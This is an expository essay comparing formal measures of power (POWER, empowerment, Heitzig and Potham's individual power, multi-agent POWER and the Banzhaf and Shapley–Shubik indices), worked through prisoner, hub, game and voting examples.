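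For a measure of power, this is the problem of the prisoner's lamps, and the vote makes it worse. A single reward distribution can reflect how little the lamps matter. Suppose all 1,024 lamp patterns in the cell share one uniform reward, while the hub and the three rooms each have their own. The prisoner then has a POWER of 1/2 and the agent at the hub has 3/4, which is the right order. But the orbit includes every way of reassigning these rewards to states, regardless of which states are alike. In about 98% of its members, all four separate rewards go to lamp patterns and the three rooms share the common one. In those cases the prisoner has a POWER of 5/6 and the agent at the hub has 1/2, so the vote ranks the prisoner higher.

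### Goals about whole histories

So far, each goal has assigned rewards to states. But people also care about how things happen, such as reaching a summit on foot or keeping a promise. We can represent such goals by having each one assign a number between 0 and 1 to every complete history of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. A situation's score is then the average, over goals, of the value of the best history the agent can bring about.

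If those numbers are independent and uniform, the layout of the building doesn't affect the score. The agent has three actions at every step, though in the cell all three are attempts to open doors that won't open. After one step, there are three possible histories from both the hub and the cell, so both score 3/4. After two steps, there are nine from each, and both score 9/10. The prisoner can't leave, but he can try the first door and then the second, and that sequence has a high value under some possible goals.

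The same holds for a choice between actions. Suppose an agent stands on a landing with one door to the hub and another to the cell. If the agent is patient and its goal concerns states, it should choose the hub for 3/4 of reward functions. If its goal concerns whole histories, each door is equally likely to begin the best history, because equally many histories begin with each. An orbit vote also ties, because we can pair the histories that start with one door with those that start with the other.

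Chance makes the result even stranger, because the prisoner scores higher than an agent in the rewired hub, though he has just as little control over where he ends up. Every door in that hub leads to a random room, so each action leads to one of three equally likely histories, and the action's value is the average of their three numbers. Averages vary less than single draws, so the best of the three averages is worth only about 0.64, while the prisoner scores 0.75.

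It helps to record only the states the agent passes through in the history, not its actions. The agent at the hub then has three histories and the prisoner has one. Defining goals over these histories also counts the agent's ability to choose again, which ordinary POWER does not. Over three steps, an agent whose rooms send it back to the hub has nine histories and scores 0.9, while an agent at the ordinary hub still scores 0.75. However, someone has to decide that trying a locked door doesn't count as part of what happens, and the problem with the lamps returns if each pattern of lamps is a state.

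If a share $p$ of the probability goes to independent goals about states and the rest to goals about histories that include actions, the hub's lead over the cell is $p/4$. The building's structure therefore matters only to the extent that the goals are about states. Tarsney considers agents that also have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to seeking power is as likely as an aversion, so options that give more power might still be favored overall. That seems right when the agent also cares about outcomes, but under independent goals over whole histories, those options are not favored.

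### Goals the agent would never have

One could avoid these results by including only goals that the agent might plausibly have. Thorstad's objection to rearranged goals suggests this restriction. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who wants to rob her. Thorstad says that he could not easily have had those values, and that adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to choose a crime. He calls the rearranged goals "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has.

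This is a serious objection to using the vote to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to using it to define power. Thorstad has the power to rob the old lady even though his character makes it almost certain that he won't, just as Mill had authority over his wife that he didn't want. A measure that left out every goal foreign to the agent would come close to the exercise fallacy. Thorstad also remarks that an agent might seek power in this sense to save the whales. This isn't an objection to the definition either, because power-to is meant to leave open what the agent would do with it.

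An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), objects that the theorems are "designer-neutral", meaning that they assume almost nothing about how people choose the goals of the systems they build. Thorstad doubts that strong conclusions can follow from so little. Again, a measure of power has some reason to be neutral. If two agents can do exactly the same things, it seems wrong to say that one has more power because its designer gave it different wants. And if we fit the distribution ever more closely to what an agent is likely to want, we return to the original problem, that a contented prisoner has maximal POWER.

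Complete neutrality between goals has the opposite problem, because it counts the prisoner's dreams and the order in which he tries the doors towards his power. It might be better to count the goals that someone in the agent's position could reasonably have, whether or not this agent has them. Trying locked doors in a particular order would then count for very little, while getting out would count for a lot, even for a prisoner who likes his cell. Someone has to judge which goals are reasonable, because the mathematics can't determine that. Some other measures make this judgement explicit by requiring the modeller to list the goals.

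## Measuring power by the goals an agent could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power using a list of goals that the modeller writes down in advance. They want a quantity that an AI system could increase to make people better able to get what they want, without finding out what any particular person wants. They don't use empowerment because it measures influence in bits, which have no clear connection to attaining goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive most of their formula from axioms.

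A *goal* here is a set of states, and the agent attains it by entering any of them. The *goal family* is the list of goals. For the hub and the cell, the family contains four goals: one for being in the cell and one for being in each of the three rooms.

### Capability

An agent's *capability* for a goal is the discounted probability that it would attain the goal if it pursued it. For each goal $g$, the modeller supplies a policy $\pi_g$ that describes how the agent would behave if $g$ were its goal. Capability is then

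$$C(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing further can happen,} \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi_g}\left[C(s', g)\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula is easiest to apply by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is to be in the first room and $\gamma = 0.9$. The capability is 1 in that room, 0.9 at the hub, which is one step away, and 0.81 in the corridor that leads to the hub. It is 0 in the cell and the other two rooms.

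Capability always lies between 0 and 1, so no single goal can dominate the total the way a very large reward can. The policy $\pi_g$ need not be the best one. In the shop with 10,000 scratch cards, a customer who wants to win picks a card at random, so his capability is 1 in 10,000 whether or not the winning card already exists. The assistant who knows which card wins has a capability of 1. The difference comes only from their policies, since the shop is the same.

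Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about capability:

- It depends only on the probabilities of what would happen.
- It is 0 exactly when the agent has no chance of attaining the goal.
- It is 1 once the agent attains the goal and less than 1 before that, because a goal may stop mattering while the agent is still on its way.
- Until then, it depends only on how capable the agent might be one step later, and with what probabilities.
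- Better prospects at the next step mean more capability, and a small change in prospects makes only a small difference.
- If two situations carry the same chance of the same result, that shared part doesn't affect which of them is better.

These axioms don't fully determine the formula. They would allow, for example, a version that gives extra weight to the best prospects. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version that satisfies them and call this a pragmatic choice.

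The definition has the form "the agent would attain the goal if it pursued it", and philosophers have long tried to explain ability with such conditionals. Kearl and Wallace argue that even the best recent attempts face counterexamples and take for granted the ability to perform basic actions. They regard this as a fault in an explanation of what ability is, but not in a theory that only has to identify which claims about ability are true. A measure of power is closer to the second kind of theory, because we can take the ability to try a door as given and work out what follows.

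### Individual power

*Individual power* adds up the agent's capabilities, after raising each to an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1, and takes the logarithm:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s, g)^{\zeta}.$$

With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, the prisoner is certain to attain one of the four goals and has no chance of attaining the others, so the sum is 1 and his power is 0 bits. The agent at the hub can attain any of three goals, so its power is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If the doors work 90% of the time and otherwise lead to one of the other rooms, each of the three capabilities is 0.9. The sum is then $3 \times 0.81 = 2.43$, which gives about 1.28 bits. The goal of being in the cell adds nothing to the hub agent's sum in either case, because no door leads there. But the family of goals has to include it, because without it the prisoner's sum would be 0 and his power would be minus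 infinity.

Seven axioms lead to this formula, and each expresses a judgement about power:

1. *Neutrality.* Power depends on how many goals the agent could attain and how well, not on which goals they are. Someone who can reach only the library has as much power as someone who can reach only the pub.
2. *Monotonicity.* Becoming more capable of any goal gives the agent more power, and small changes in capability make small differences.
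3. *Independence.* A goal that the agent would attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives it more power.
4. *Unreachable goals.* Adding a goal that the agent has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
5. *Reliability.* Moving some capability from a goal the agent is worse at to one it is better at increases its power. Dependable control over a few things is worth more than patchy control over many.
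6. *Delay.* Postponing every goal by the same amount doesn't change how situations rank.
7. *Additivity.* Powers in unconnected parts of life add up. An agent that operates two separate hubs at once can bring about nine combinations of rooms, and $\log_2 9$ is twice $\log_2 3$.

Heitzig and Potham prove that the first four axioms require a sum over goals, with the same increasing function applied to each capability. The fifth makes that function curve upwards, the sixth makes it a power of the capability, and the seventh adds the logarithm. Together, the axioms leave only the unit and the exact exponent undetermined.

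Neutrality and independence closely resemble two of the axioms from which Pattanaik and Xu derived their counting measure, and the result is again a kind of count. If every capability is 0 or 1, individual power is the logarithm of the number of goals the agent can attain. Because this measure counts goals rather than options, the modeller can leave out distinctions that don't matter. If the goals concern only where a prisoner is, he scores 0 bits even with ten lamps, because he can attain only one goal.

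### The exponent and the role of chance

An exponent of 1 would break the reliability axiom. Heitzig and Potham show this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The coin tosses have four possible results, and the agent can give any one of them a probability of one half. With an exponent of 1, both sums are 2. Raising the exponent to 2 leaves the sum for the certain outcomes at 2 but lowers the sum for the coin tosses to $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$.

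The following table applies both exponents to the hub, with the same four goals and no discounting:

| Situation | Individual power, exponent 1 | Individual power, exponent 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reliable doors | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Three doors that work 90% of the time | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Two reliable doors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each door leads to one of the two rooms with a different number | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
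| Every door leads to a random room | 0 | −1.58 | 0 |
| Cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either exponent, individual power is clearly higher for three doors that nearly always work than for two perfect ones, while empowerment is barely higher. However, an exponent of 2 penalizes unreliability fairly heavily. Three unreliable doors must work about 82% of the time to match two perfect ones, although an agent equally likely to want any of the three rooms would succeed as often with three doors that work 67% of the time as with two perfect ones.

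The results in the lower rows are harder to accept. In the rewired hub, every door leads to a random room, so the agent has no more influence over where it goes than the prisoner, who has none. Yet any exponent above 1 gives the agent less power than the prisoner. The agent in the fourth row has some control, since it can avoid any one room, but with an exponent of 2 it also scores lower than the prisoner.

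Heitzig and Potham accept negative scores and use them to argue for an exponent of 2. Suppose there are $k$ possible outcomes. If the agent decides which one happens, its score is $\log_2 k$ bits. If the outcome is certain, neither the agent nor "nature" has any power, and the score is 0. If all outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, nature has all the power, and they think the score should be $-\log_2 k$, as far below 0 as full control is above it. An exponent of 2 gives exactly this value. They also point out that this exponent simplifies the formula relating individual power to empowerment.

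This symmetry doesn't match the ordinary idea of power, since people don't think that a roulette wheel takes power away from someone who had none. A prisoner whose guards move him to a random cell every night is no less powerful than one who stays put, though he may well be worse off. The negative score seems to measure both how unpredictable the agent's future is and how little the agent can do about it.

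The philosopher Mandelkern describes a conflict in the idea of ability that helps to explain the trouble. It is natural to think that people are able to do something only if it is under their control, and also that anyone who does something is able to do it. These two thoughts conflict when someone succeeds by a fluke. Capability fits the second thought. In the rewired hub, the agent has a capability of 1/3 for each room, entirely through luck. Raising capabilities to an exponent reduces the credit for luck, but it also reduces the credit for imperfect control, because a probability of success doesn't show how much of the success is due to luck and how much to control.

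### What attaining goals implies about influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power and empowerment constrain each other. The link between them is *goal revelation*, the amount of information that the agent's path through the states gives an observer about which goal it was pursuing. If $G$ is the goal, which the observer considers equally likely to be any of the $N$ in the family, and $\xi$ is the path, then

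$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G; \xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The leftmost quantity, $B(s)$, is a lower bound that increases with individual power. The second is goal revelation. The third is the directed information from the agent's actions to its path under its actual behavior, and the last is empowerment over the whole path. The lower bound requires that no path attains two goals and that the agent hasn't attained any goal at the start.

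The proof has four steps:

1. An observer watches the path and guesses whichever goal it attained. The guess is right at least as often as the agent attains the goal it is pursuing, so the chance of a right guess, averaged over goals, is at least $2^{I(s)}/N$.
2. Someone who usually guesses right can't be very uncertain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this exact. If the chance of a wrong guess is at most $e$, the remaining uncertainty is at most $h(e) + e \log_2 (N-1)$, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. Subtracting this from the initial $\log_2 N$ bits, with $e = 1 - 2^{I(s)}/N$, gives $B(s)$. When $I(s)$ is below 0, the floor is simply 0.
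3. A goal can affect the path only through the agent's actions. The path therefore can't carry more information about the goal than the actions supply.
4. The agent's real behaviour is one of the behaviours that empowerment maximises over, so it can't supply more information than the maximum.

In the hub whose doors work 90% of the time, with the three rooms as goals, revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 1.02 bits. The floor is also 1.02 bits with an exponent of 1, so the whole chain is tight, but it drops to 0.69 bits with an exponent of 2.

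The floor differs from individual power itself, which is 1.28 bits in this hub and so exceeds empowerment. But the theorem implies that an agent with no empowerment can't have individual power above 0 when the goals meet its conditions, because an agent can't be good at attaining many separate goals if its actions don't affect the world.

### Useless switches and swapped controls

The world can respond to an agent in ways that help with none of its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person in a hub with four doors and a board of seven switches. The person has four goals, each of which is to be in a different room behind the doors. A machine decides whether the doors or the switches work.

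If only the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven at each step or leave them alone. Over three steps that makes $8^3 = 512$ different paths and 9 bits of empowerment. If only the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or keep waiting, which makes 13 paths and 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore more than 5 bits higher with the switches. But with the switches the person attains nothing and reveals nothing about their goal, while with the doors they are certain to attain whichever goal they have and reveal all 2 bits of information about it. Individual power is 2 bits with the doors and minus infinity with the switches.

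Empowerment over final states alone is also higher for the board, at 6 bits against 2.32. Adding more switches and more steps widens the gap without limit. The person could use the switches to tell an observer which room they want, but the doors would still be shut.

This is the prisoner's lamps case, except that we are now comparing two ways of helping the same person. A machine that maximised the person's empowerment would turn off the doors to keep the switches working.

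Revealing a goal doesn't guarantee attaining it either. Suppose a person has one of two goals and a control for each. The right control works 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer gains 0.9 bits about the goal on average. If the controls are swapped without the person's knowledge, an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome as well as before, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, but the person's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0.

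This matters in practice because engineers have used this kind of information to train interfaces for people. In *First Contact* (2022), Reddy, Levine and Dragan wanted to turn a user's raw signals, such as those from a muscle or an eye, into actions without knowing what the user was trying to do. They scored each interface by the mutual information between the user's commands and the resulting changes in the world, and tested the score on 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount that Reddy's team noticed that shuffling the keys leaves this information the same. The team's remedy relied on users giving noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, whereas capability detects the shuffle without that assumption.

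### How often the measures agree

The switch board and the swapped controls are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states, with eight actions available in every state. Each action could lead to five outcomes, with probabilities drawn at random for each action. Each outcome was also a goal, and the agent always took the action most likely to attain its goal. The researchers used an exponent of 1.

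The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Most of the information about the goal that was missing from the paths was lost to chance in the outcomes. Some was also lost because the same action was best for two different goals in about a third of the states.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly the quantities ranked the 50 states in an environment. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when two states are as likely to be in opposite orders as in the same order. It averaged 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. The floor ranks these states exactly as individual power does, so empowerment and individual power put about 79% of pairs of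 states in the same order.

Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor were in 41.8%. States picked at random would match only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The disagreements were also mild. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of the others for revelation. Agreement fell when there were more actions and outcomes.

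Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the setup makes the measures more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches, and the agent always knows what its actions do, so no controls are swapped. The correlations therefore show how much the measures differ even when neither problem arises.

### Which goals to list

The prisoner's lamps add nothing to his individual power only because they aren't on the list of goals. If every pattern of ten lamps is a goal, he has 10 bits again. Under neutrality, all the listed goals count equally, so splitting one goal into two, one with a lamp on and one with it off, raises the score of an agent that controls the lamp, just as splitting a state raised the count of states.

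Heitzig and Potham recognise that a family of goals may contain many variations of one goal and only one version of another, or goals of very different breadth. They suggest treating every state as a goal instead, so that nobody has to choose the goals. But this makes the list of goals as arbitrary as the list of states, and the problem with the lamps returns.

The breadth of the goals can even decide which of two situations gives more power. Recall Tarsney's two hubs, one with doors that each rule out a room and one with doors that each favour a room. Here are their scores in bits, with an exponent of 2:

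| Goals in the family | Doors that rule out a room | Doors that favour a room |
|---|---|---|
| Be in one particular room | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Be in either of two particular rooms | 1.58 | 0.94 |

With broader goals, the measure also counts the power to prevent things, since avoiding the first room is the same as being in the second or third. One could treat every nonempty set of places as a goal, which gives 15 goals for the cell and the three rooms. The prisoner attains the eight that include the cell and scores 3 bits, while the agent in the ordinary hub attains all but one and scores 3.81. An agent whose doors rule out a room now scores 3.25 bits, sensibly more than the prisoner. But the prisoner no longer scores 0, because his being in the cell is counted eight times, once for each set that includes it.

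A similar problem arises when one path attains several goals in turn. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version requires every state to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power from being negative. A passenger might be locked in a train that will pass through three more stations, where being at each station is a goal. Without discounting, the passenger attains all four goals, including being at the present station, and has 2 bits of power despite having no choice. The agent at the hub also has 2 bits under this rule, because being in the hub now counts as a goal. With a discount rate of 0.9, a passenger on a long enough line has almost 2.4 bits, more than the 1.78 bits of the agent at the hub.

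Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version can avoid this because they recommend using a family of goals in which every path attains exactly one, which gives the passenger a score of 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get the same effect by counting only the first goal that a path attains. That seems artificial for a person who wants to visit two places, and they describe it as a device for analysis rather than a claim about what people want.

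They also offer a bound for goals that overlap, which compares pursuit with chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent attains the goal it pursues, and let $q$ be the probability that its path attains a goal picked at random. Then

$$I(G; \xi) \;\ge\; p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For the passenger, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the bound is 0. It is also 0 for the prisoner and for the agent in the rewired hub, since neither does any better by trying. Capability doesn't separate success through control from success through luck, and this comparison comes close to supplying what seemed to be missing. But the bound is also positive for the swapped controls, because an agent that never gets what it pursues also departs from chance. Anyone using the bound would have to check that $p$ is larger than $q$.

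This leaves open which goals belong in the family. Heitzig and Potham would draw them from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, which avoids collecting data about any one person. They also consider weighting goals by how likely a particular person is to have them, and updating the weights as evidence comes in. If the weights eventually covered only the goals that person actually has, the problem of the contented prisoner would return.

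### How the agent would behave

Capability also depends on $\pi_g$, the modeller's account of what the agent would do to pursue each goal. In the case of the swapped controls, capability is 0 only if the person keeps using the wrong control. If they discovered the swap, they would use the other one, and their capability would return to 0.9. The modeller therefore has to decide how much learning to allow.

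Modelling people's behaviour realistically sometimes gives a better measure of their power than assuming they act ideally. Suppose a person wants either A or B and has a button for each, but presses the wrong one 10% of the time. With a discount rate of 0.99 and an exponent of 2, their power is 0.67 bits. Now suppose the machine asks for confirmation, the person also gets this wrong 10% of the time, and an unconfirmed choice starts the process again. Their power rises to 0.89 bits, because confirmation catches most mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that asking once is best in this case, since the delay from further questions outweighs the benefit of fewer errors. Empowerment gives no reason to ask even once, because it ignores the person's mistakes.

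Mistakes can also make extra options harmful. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option that meets their goal as to pick any other given option. With an exponent of 2, their power peaks at 1.47 bits, when they have nine options. With 100 options, they find the right one only 9% of the time and their power is −0.25 bits, less than a prisoner's. It is plausible that a hundred unlabelled buttons are less useful than nine, but less plausible that someone with a hundred buttons has less power than someone with none, particularly if they could cover most of them up.

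The 2025 version assumes that people expect the machine to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This assumption isn't meant to be realistic, and Heitzig and Potham say they include it to give the machine a reason to make promises. That may be sensible when designing a machine's objective, but it makes the result a less trustworthy measure of how much power people have.

Heitzig and Potham let the modeller represent a person as acting partly from habit and partly in pursuit of their goal, which can make the measure understate the person's power. Suppose a woman at the hub takes the first door out of habit 80% of the time, whatever room she wants, and otherwise takes the door to the room she wants. Her capability is 1 for the first room and 0.2 for each of the others, so with an exponent of 2 her power is only 0.11 bits. This low score seems right if the habit is a compulsion.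 But if she could drop the habit whenever she cared enough, she has all the power that the three doors provide, and the score is too low because it reflects how she usually behaves rather than what she is able to do.

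## Power among several agents

Suppose a guard stands in the hub and can lock doors before the agent tries any of them. The building hasn't changed, but the agent's power now depends on the guard. If the rooms have independent uniform rewards and no door is locked, the agent can expect 3/4 from its favourite room. If the guard locks one door at random, the agent takes the better of the other two rooms and expects 2/3. If the guard knows the agent's preferences and locks its favourite room, the agent gets its second choice, which is worth 1/2 on average, the same as the cell. If the guard leaves only the agent's least favourite room open, the agent expects 1/4.

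A Markov decision process, which models a single agent, can include a guard who locks doors at random by treating his choice as a chance event. But its transition probabilities don't depend on the reward function, so it can't include a guard who responds to what the agent wants.

### The best reply to what others do

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), by Jacob Stavrianos (midco) and Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), extends POWER to games with several players. Its example is a team project in which each member has their own goal for the finished work. If your teammates do whatever you ask, you can get the best result available, and if they sabotage everything you do, you get the worst. Usually they pursue their own goals, and what you can achieve is somewhere in between.

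In their model, each player $i$ draws a *type* $t_i$, which represents that player's goal, and then everyone chooses an action at the same time. A strategy $\sigma_i$ specifies what player $i$ does for each type, possibly with some randomness, and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. Let $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ be the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$. This is an average over the types the others may have, given $i$'s own type, and over what they would then do. A player's POWER is the expected reward from the best action, averaged over the player's possible goals:

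$$\mathrm{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right].$$

The player's own strategy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so someone who plays badly has as much POWER as someone who plays well against the same opponents. The measure distinguishes having power from using it.

### Hide-and-seek

Two people play hide-and-seek in the three rooms. The hider enters one room and the seeker searches one. The seeker gets 1 if they choose the same room, and otherwise the hider gets 1, so their rewards always add up to 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so POWER is just the best result that player could expect against the other's strategy:

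| Hider's strategy | Seeker's strategy | Hider's POWER | Seeker's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random room | Random room | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always the first room | Random room | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Random room | Always the first room | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Always the first room | Always the first room | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row the seeker wins every time, but the hider could win every time by choosing another room, so both have a POWER of 1.

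Stavrianos and Turner prove a general result about games like this one. If the players' rewards always add up to $c$, their POWER adds up to at least $c$. It adds up to exactly $c$ only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof compares the best action with the one each player's strategy selects:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i\right] \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \sigma_i(t_i)}\left[f_i\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i\right] \;=\; c.$$

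The inequality holds because the best action does at least as well as any other. The next expression is the sum of the rewards $r_i$ that the players receive, which is always $c$. The two sides are equal only if every player takes a best action for every goal they might have. In hide-and-seek, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, and only that row adds up to 1.

Similarly, in chess between two beginners, an expert could take over either side and win easily, so each side has the power to win, although they can't both win. Turner had expected total POWER to be constant in such games and was surprised that it isn't. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the total is higher the worse everyone plays, and suggests measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replies that this would make a quantity that varies look constant.

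Turner seems right about this. Two passengers can each be fully able to take the last seat on a bus, even though they can't both take it. But this also means that total POWER isn't a stock that the players divide between them. Stavrianos and Turner suggest a principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. When rewards have a constant sum, this must hold for moves from one equilibrium to another, but it needn't hold for other changes. If the hider falls into the habit of using the first room, the seeker gains 2/3 and the hider loses nothing.

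According to one conjecture, players with identical rewards each have as much POWER as the others could give them. This is not true for every set of strategies. Suppose two people both want a gate open and can open it only by lifting it together. If neither ever tries, each has a POWER of 0, although either would have a POWER of 1 if the other lifted.

### Knowing what the others will do

Adam Shimi, commenting on Stavrianos and Turner's post, points out that the definition shifts much of the difficulty of working out an agent's POWER to finding the strategies $\sigma_{-i}$, since one must first know what every other agent will do.

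One way around this is Turner's first idea, that power might be the ability to enforce your will against the best efforts of all the other players. This gives definite answers, 2/3 for the hider and 1/3 for the seeker, whatever their habits are. He decided that it wasn't quite right, and it does conflict with ordinary judgement. A president could do very little if every official, soldier and voter opposed them. The same is true of anyone else, so the measure would hardly distinguish presidents from other people.

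Another way is to assume an equilibrium, but a game may have several. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 1/2 if both swerve, 1/4 for swerving while the other goes straight, and 0 for a crash. If one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, neither can gain by changing only their own choice, and their POWER is 1 and 1/4 respectively. If they switch roles, their scores switch too. There is also an equilibrium in which each goes straight two-thirds of the time, and both have a POWER of 1/3. A driver's POWER therefore depends on which equilibrium is assumed, even though the cars and the road are the same.

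In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Measures that count the agent's own options treat this as a loss of power, even though the driver gets what they want. Turner regards the ability to commit first as a kind of power over others, but he leaves it out of the definition. The definition measures what an agent can do while the other players' strategies stay fixed, so it excludes the agent's ability to change those strategies.

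### Three voters

Measures of voting power are older than POWER and empowerment, and they give definite verdicts that anyone can check. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, name two standard ones, the Shapley–Shubik index of 1954 and the Banzhaf index of 1964. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* computes the Banzhaf index in four steps:

1. List every group of voters that can win a vote.
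2. In each group, find the voters who are *critical*, meaning that the group would lose without them.
3. Count how often each voter is critical.
4. Divide each count by the total for all voters.

The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 members and one party of 2, where 51 votes are enough to win. The two large parties have 98 votes together, and either of them has 51 with the small party, so any two parties can win. Both parties in a winning pair are critical, because the pair would lose if either left. No party is critical when all three vote together, because the other two would still win without it. Each party is therefore critical twice and has a Banzhaf index of 1/3.

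The index is the same for all three parties because any two can win together and none can win alone, just as if each had a single vote. A party with 49% of the seats needs one partner to pass anything, and so does the party with 2%. Someone who expects the small party to have less power is judging it by its resources, but the large parties' extra seats are no use to them. If the threshold rose to 52, a large party could no longer win with only the small party's support, so the small party's index would fall to 0 even though it still had 2 seats.

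In real assemblies, parties with very different numbers of seats can have equal power. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. Any two of the three leading parties had a majority, so they had equal power and the rest had none. Moravian University's *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* analyses a set of six districts in which the three smaller ones cast votes but are never critical, because winning always takes two of the larger ones.

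A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is based on all the possible orders in which voters could join a group one at a time. It is the fraction of those orders in which that voter turns the group into a winning one. This index also gives the three parties 1/3 each, but it doesn't always agree with the Banzhaf index. In an example from LibreTexts, three voters have weights of 6, 3 and 2 and need a total of 8 to win. The Banzhaf index gives them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both rank the voters in the same order, and ordinary judgement doesn't seem precise enough to choose between the figures.

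The Banzhaf count is closely related to the other measures. Suppose every other voter tosses a coin, and let $\beta$ be the chance that one voter is critical. Suppose also that she is equally likely to want the proposal to pass or to fail, and receives a reward of 1 if she gets the result she wants. She always receives the reward when she is critical and receives it half the time otherwise, so her multi-agent POWER is $\beta + \frac12(1-\beta) = \frac12 + \frac{\beta}{2}$. Her empowerment is the capacity of the channel from her vote to the result.

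| Voter | Chance of being critical | Multi-agent POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her vote alone decides | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of three, where any two win | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.19 |
| Her vote never matters | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The equal scores depend on the assumption that the parties vote by coin toss. If the two large parties never vote together, the small party is critical in both of the winning groups that could form, and each large party is critical in only one. If the large parties always vote together, the small party is never critical. The equal scores therefore describe the voting rule before anyone knows how the parties get on, and someone who knows the parties may reasonably judge their power to be unequal.

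Abizadeh gives another case with the same structure. A victim is tied up in the boot of a car, and any two of three assassins are strong enough to push the car over a cliff. All three push. No single assassin was needed, so none exercised power on Dahl's definition, which requires that something happened that otherwise wouldn't have. Abizadeh replies that each played a part, because each belongs to some pair that would have been enough and would have failed without him. A Banzhaf count gives every assassin 1/3, since it covers all the groups that might have pushed. But if the strategies are fixed so that all three always push, each assassin's multi-agent POWER is that of a voter whose vote never matters. This measure misses the assassins' power to kill together because it takes one agent at a time and holds the others' behaviour fixed.

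### Power and luck

The voter whose vote never matters still gets the result she wants half the time. Brian Barry, whose definitions Lukes and LaDawn Haglund discuss in *Power and Luck*, would call this luck. He defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as how much trying raises that probability. An actor has more power if it is decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

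Multi-agent POWER can confuse having power with happening to get what one wants. Suppose one member of a committee decides everything, and another has no vote but always happens to want what the decider wants. Both always get their way, and both have a POWER of 1, because the definition averages over the other players' types given the player's own. Empowerment and the Banzhaf index both give the member without a vote 0. POWER gives a sensible answer if one draws the players' goals independently, which lowers that member's score to 1/2. Dowding's definition does something similar by varying everyone else's preferences.

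One could also subtract what the player would have got without trying, but that requires defining what counts as not trying. Lukes and Haglund point out that doing nothing can show power, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They accept that treating inaction as a sign of power requires a baseline of what one could have expected the actor to do.

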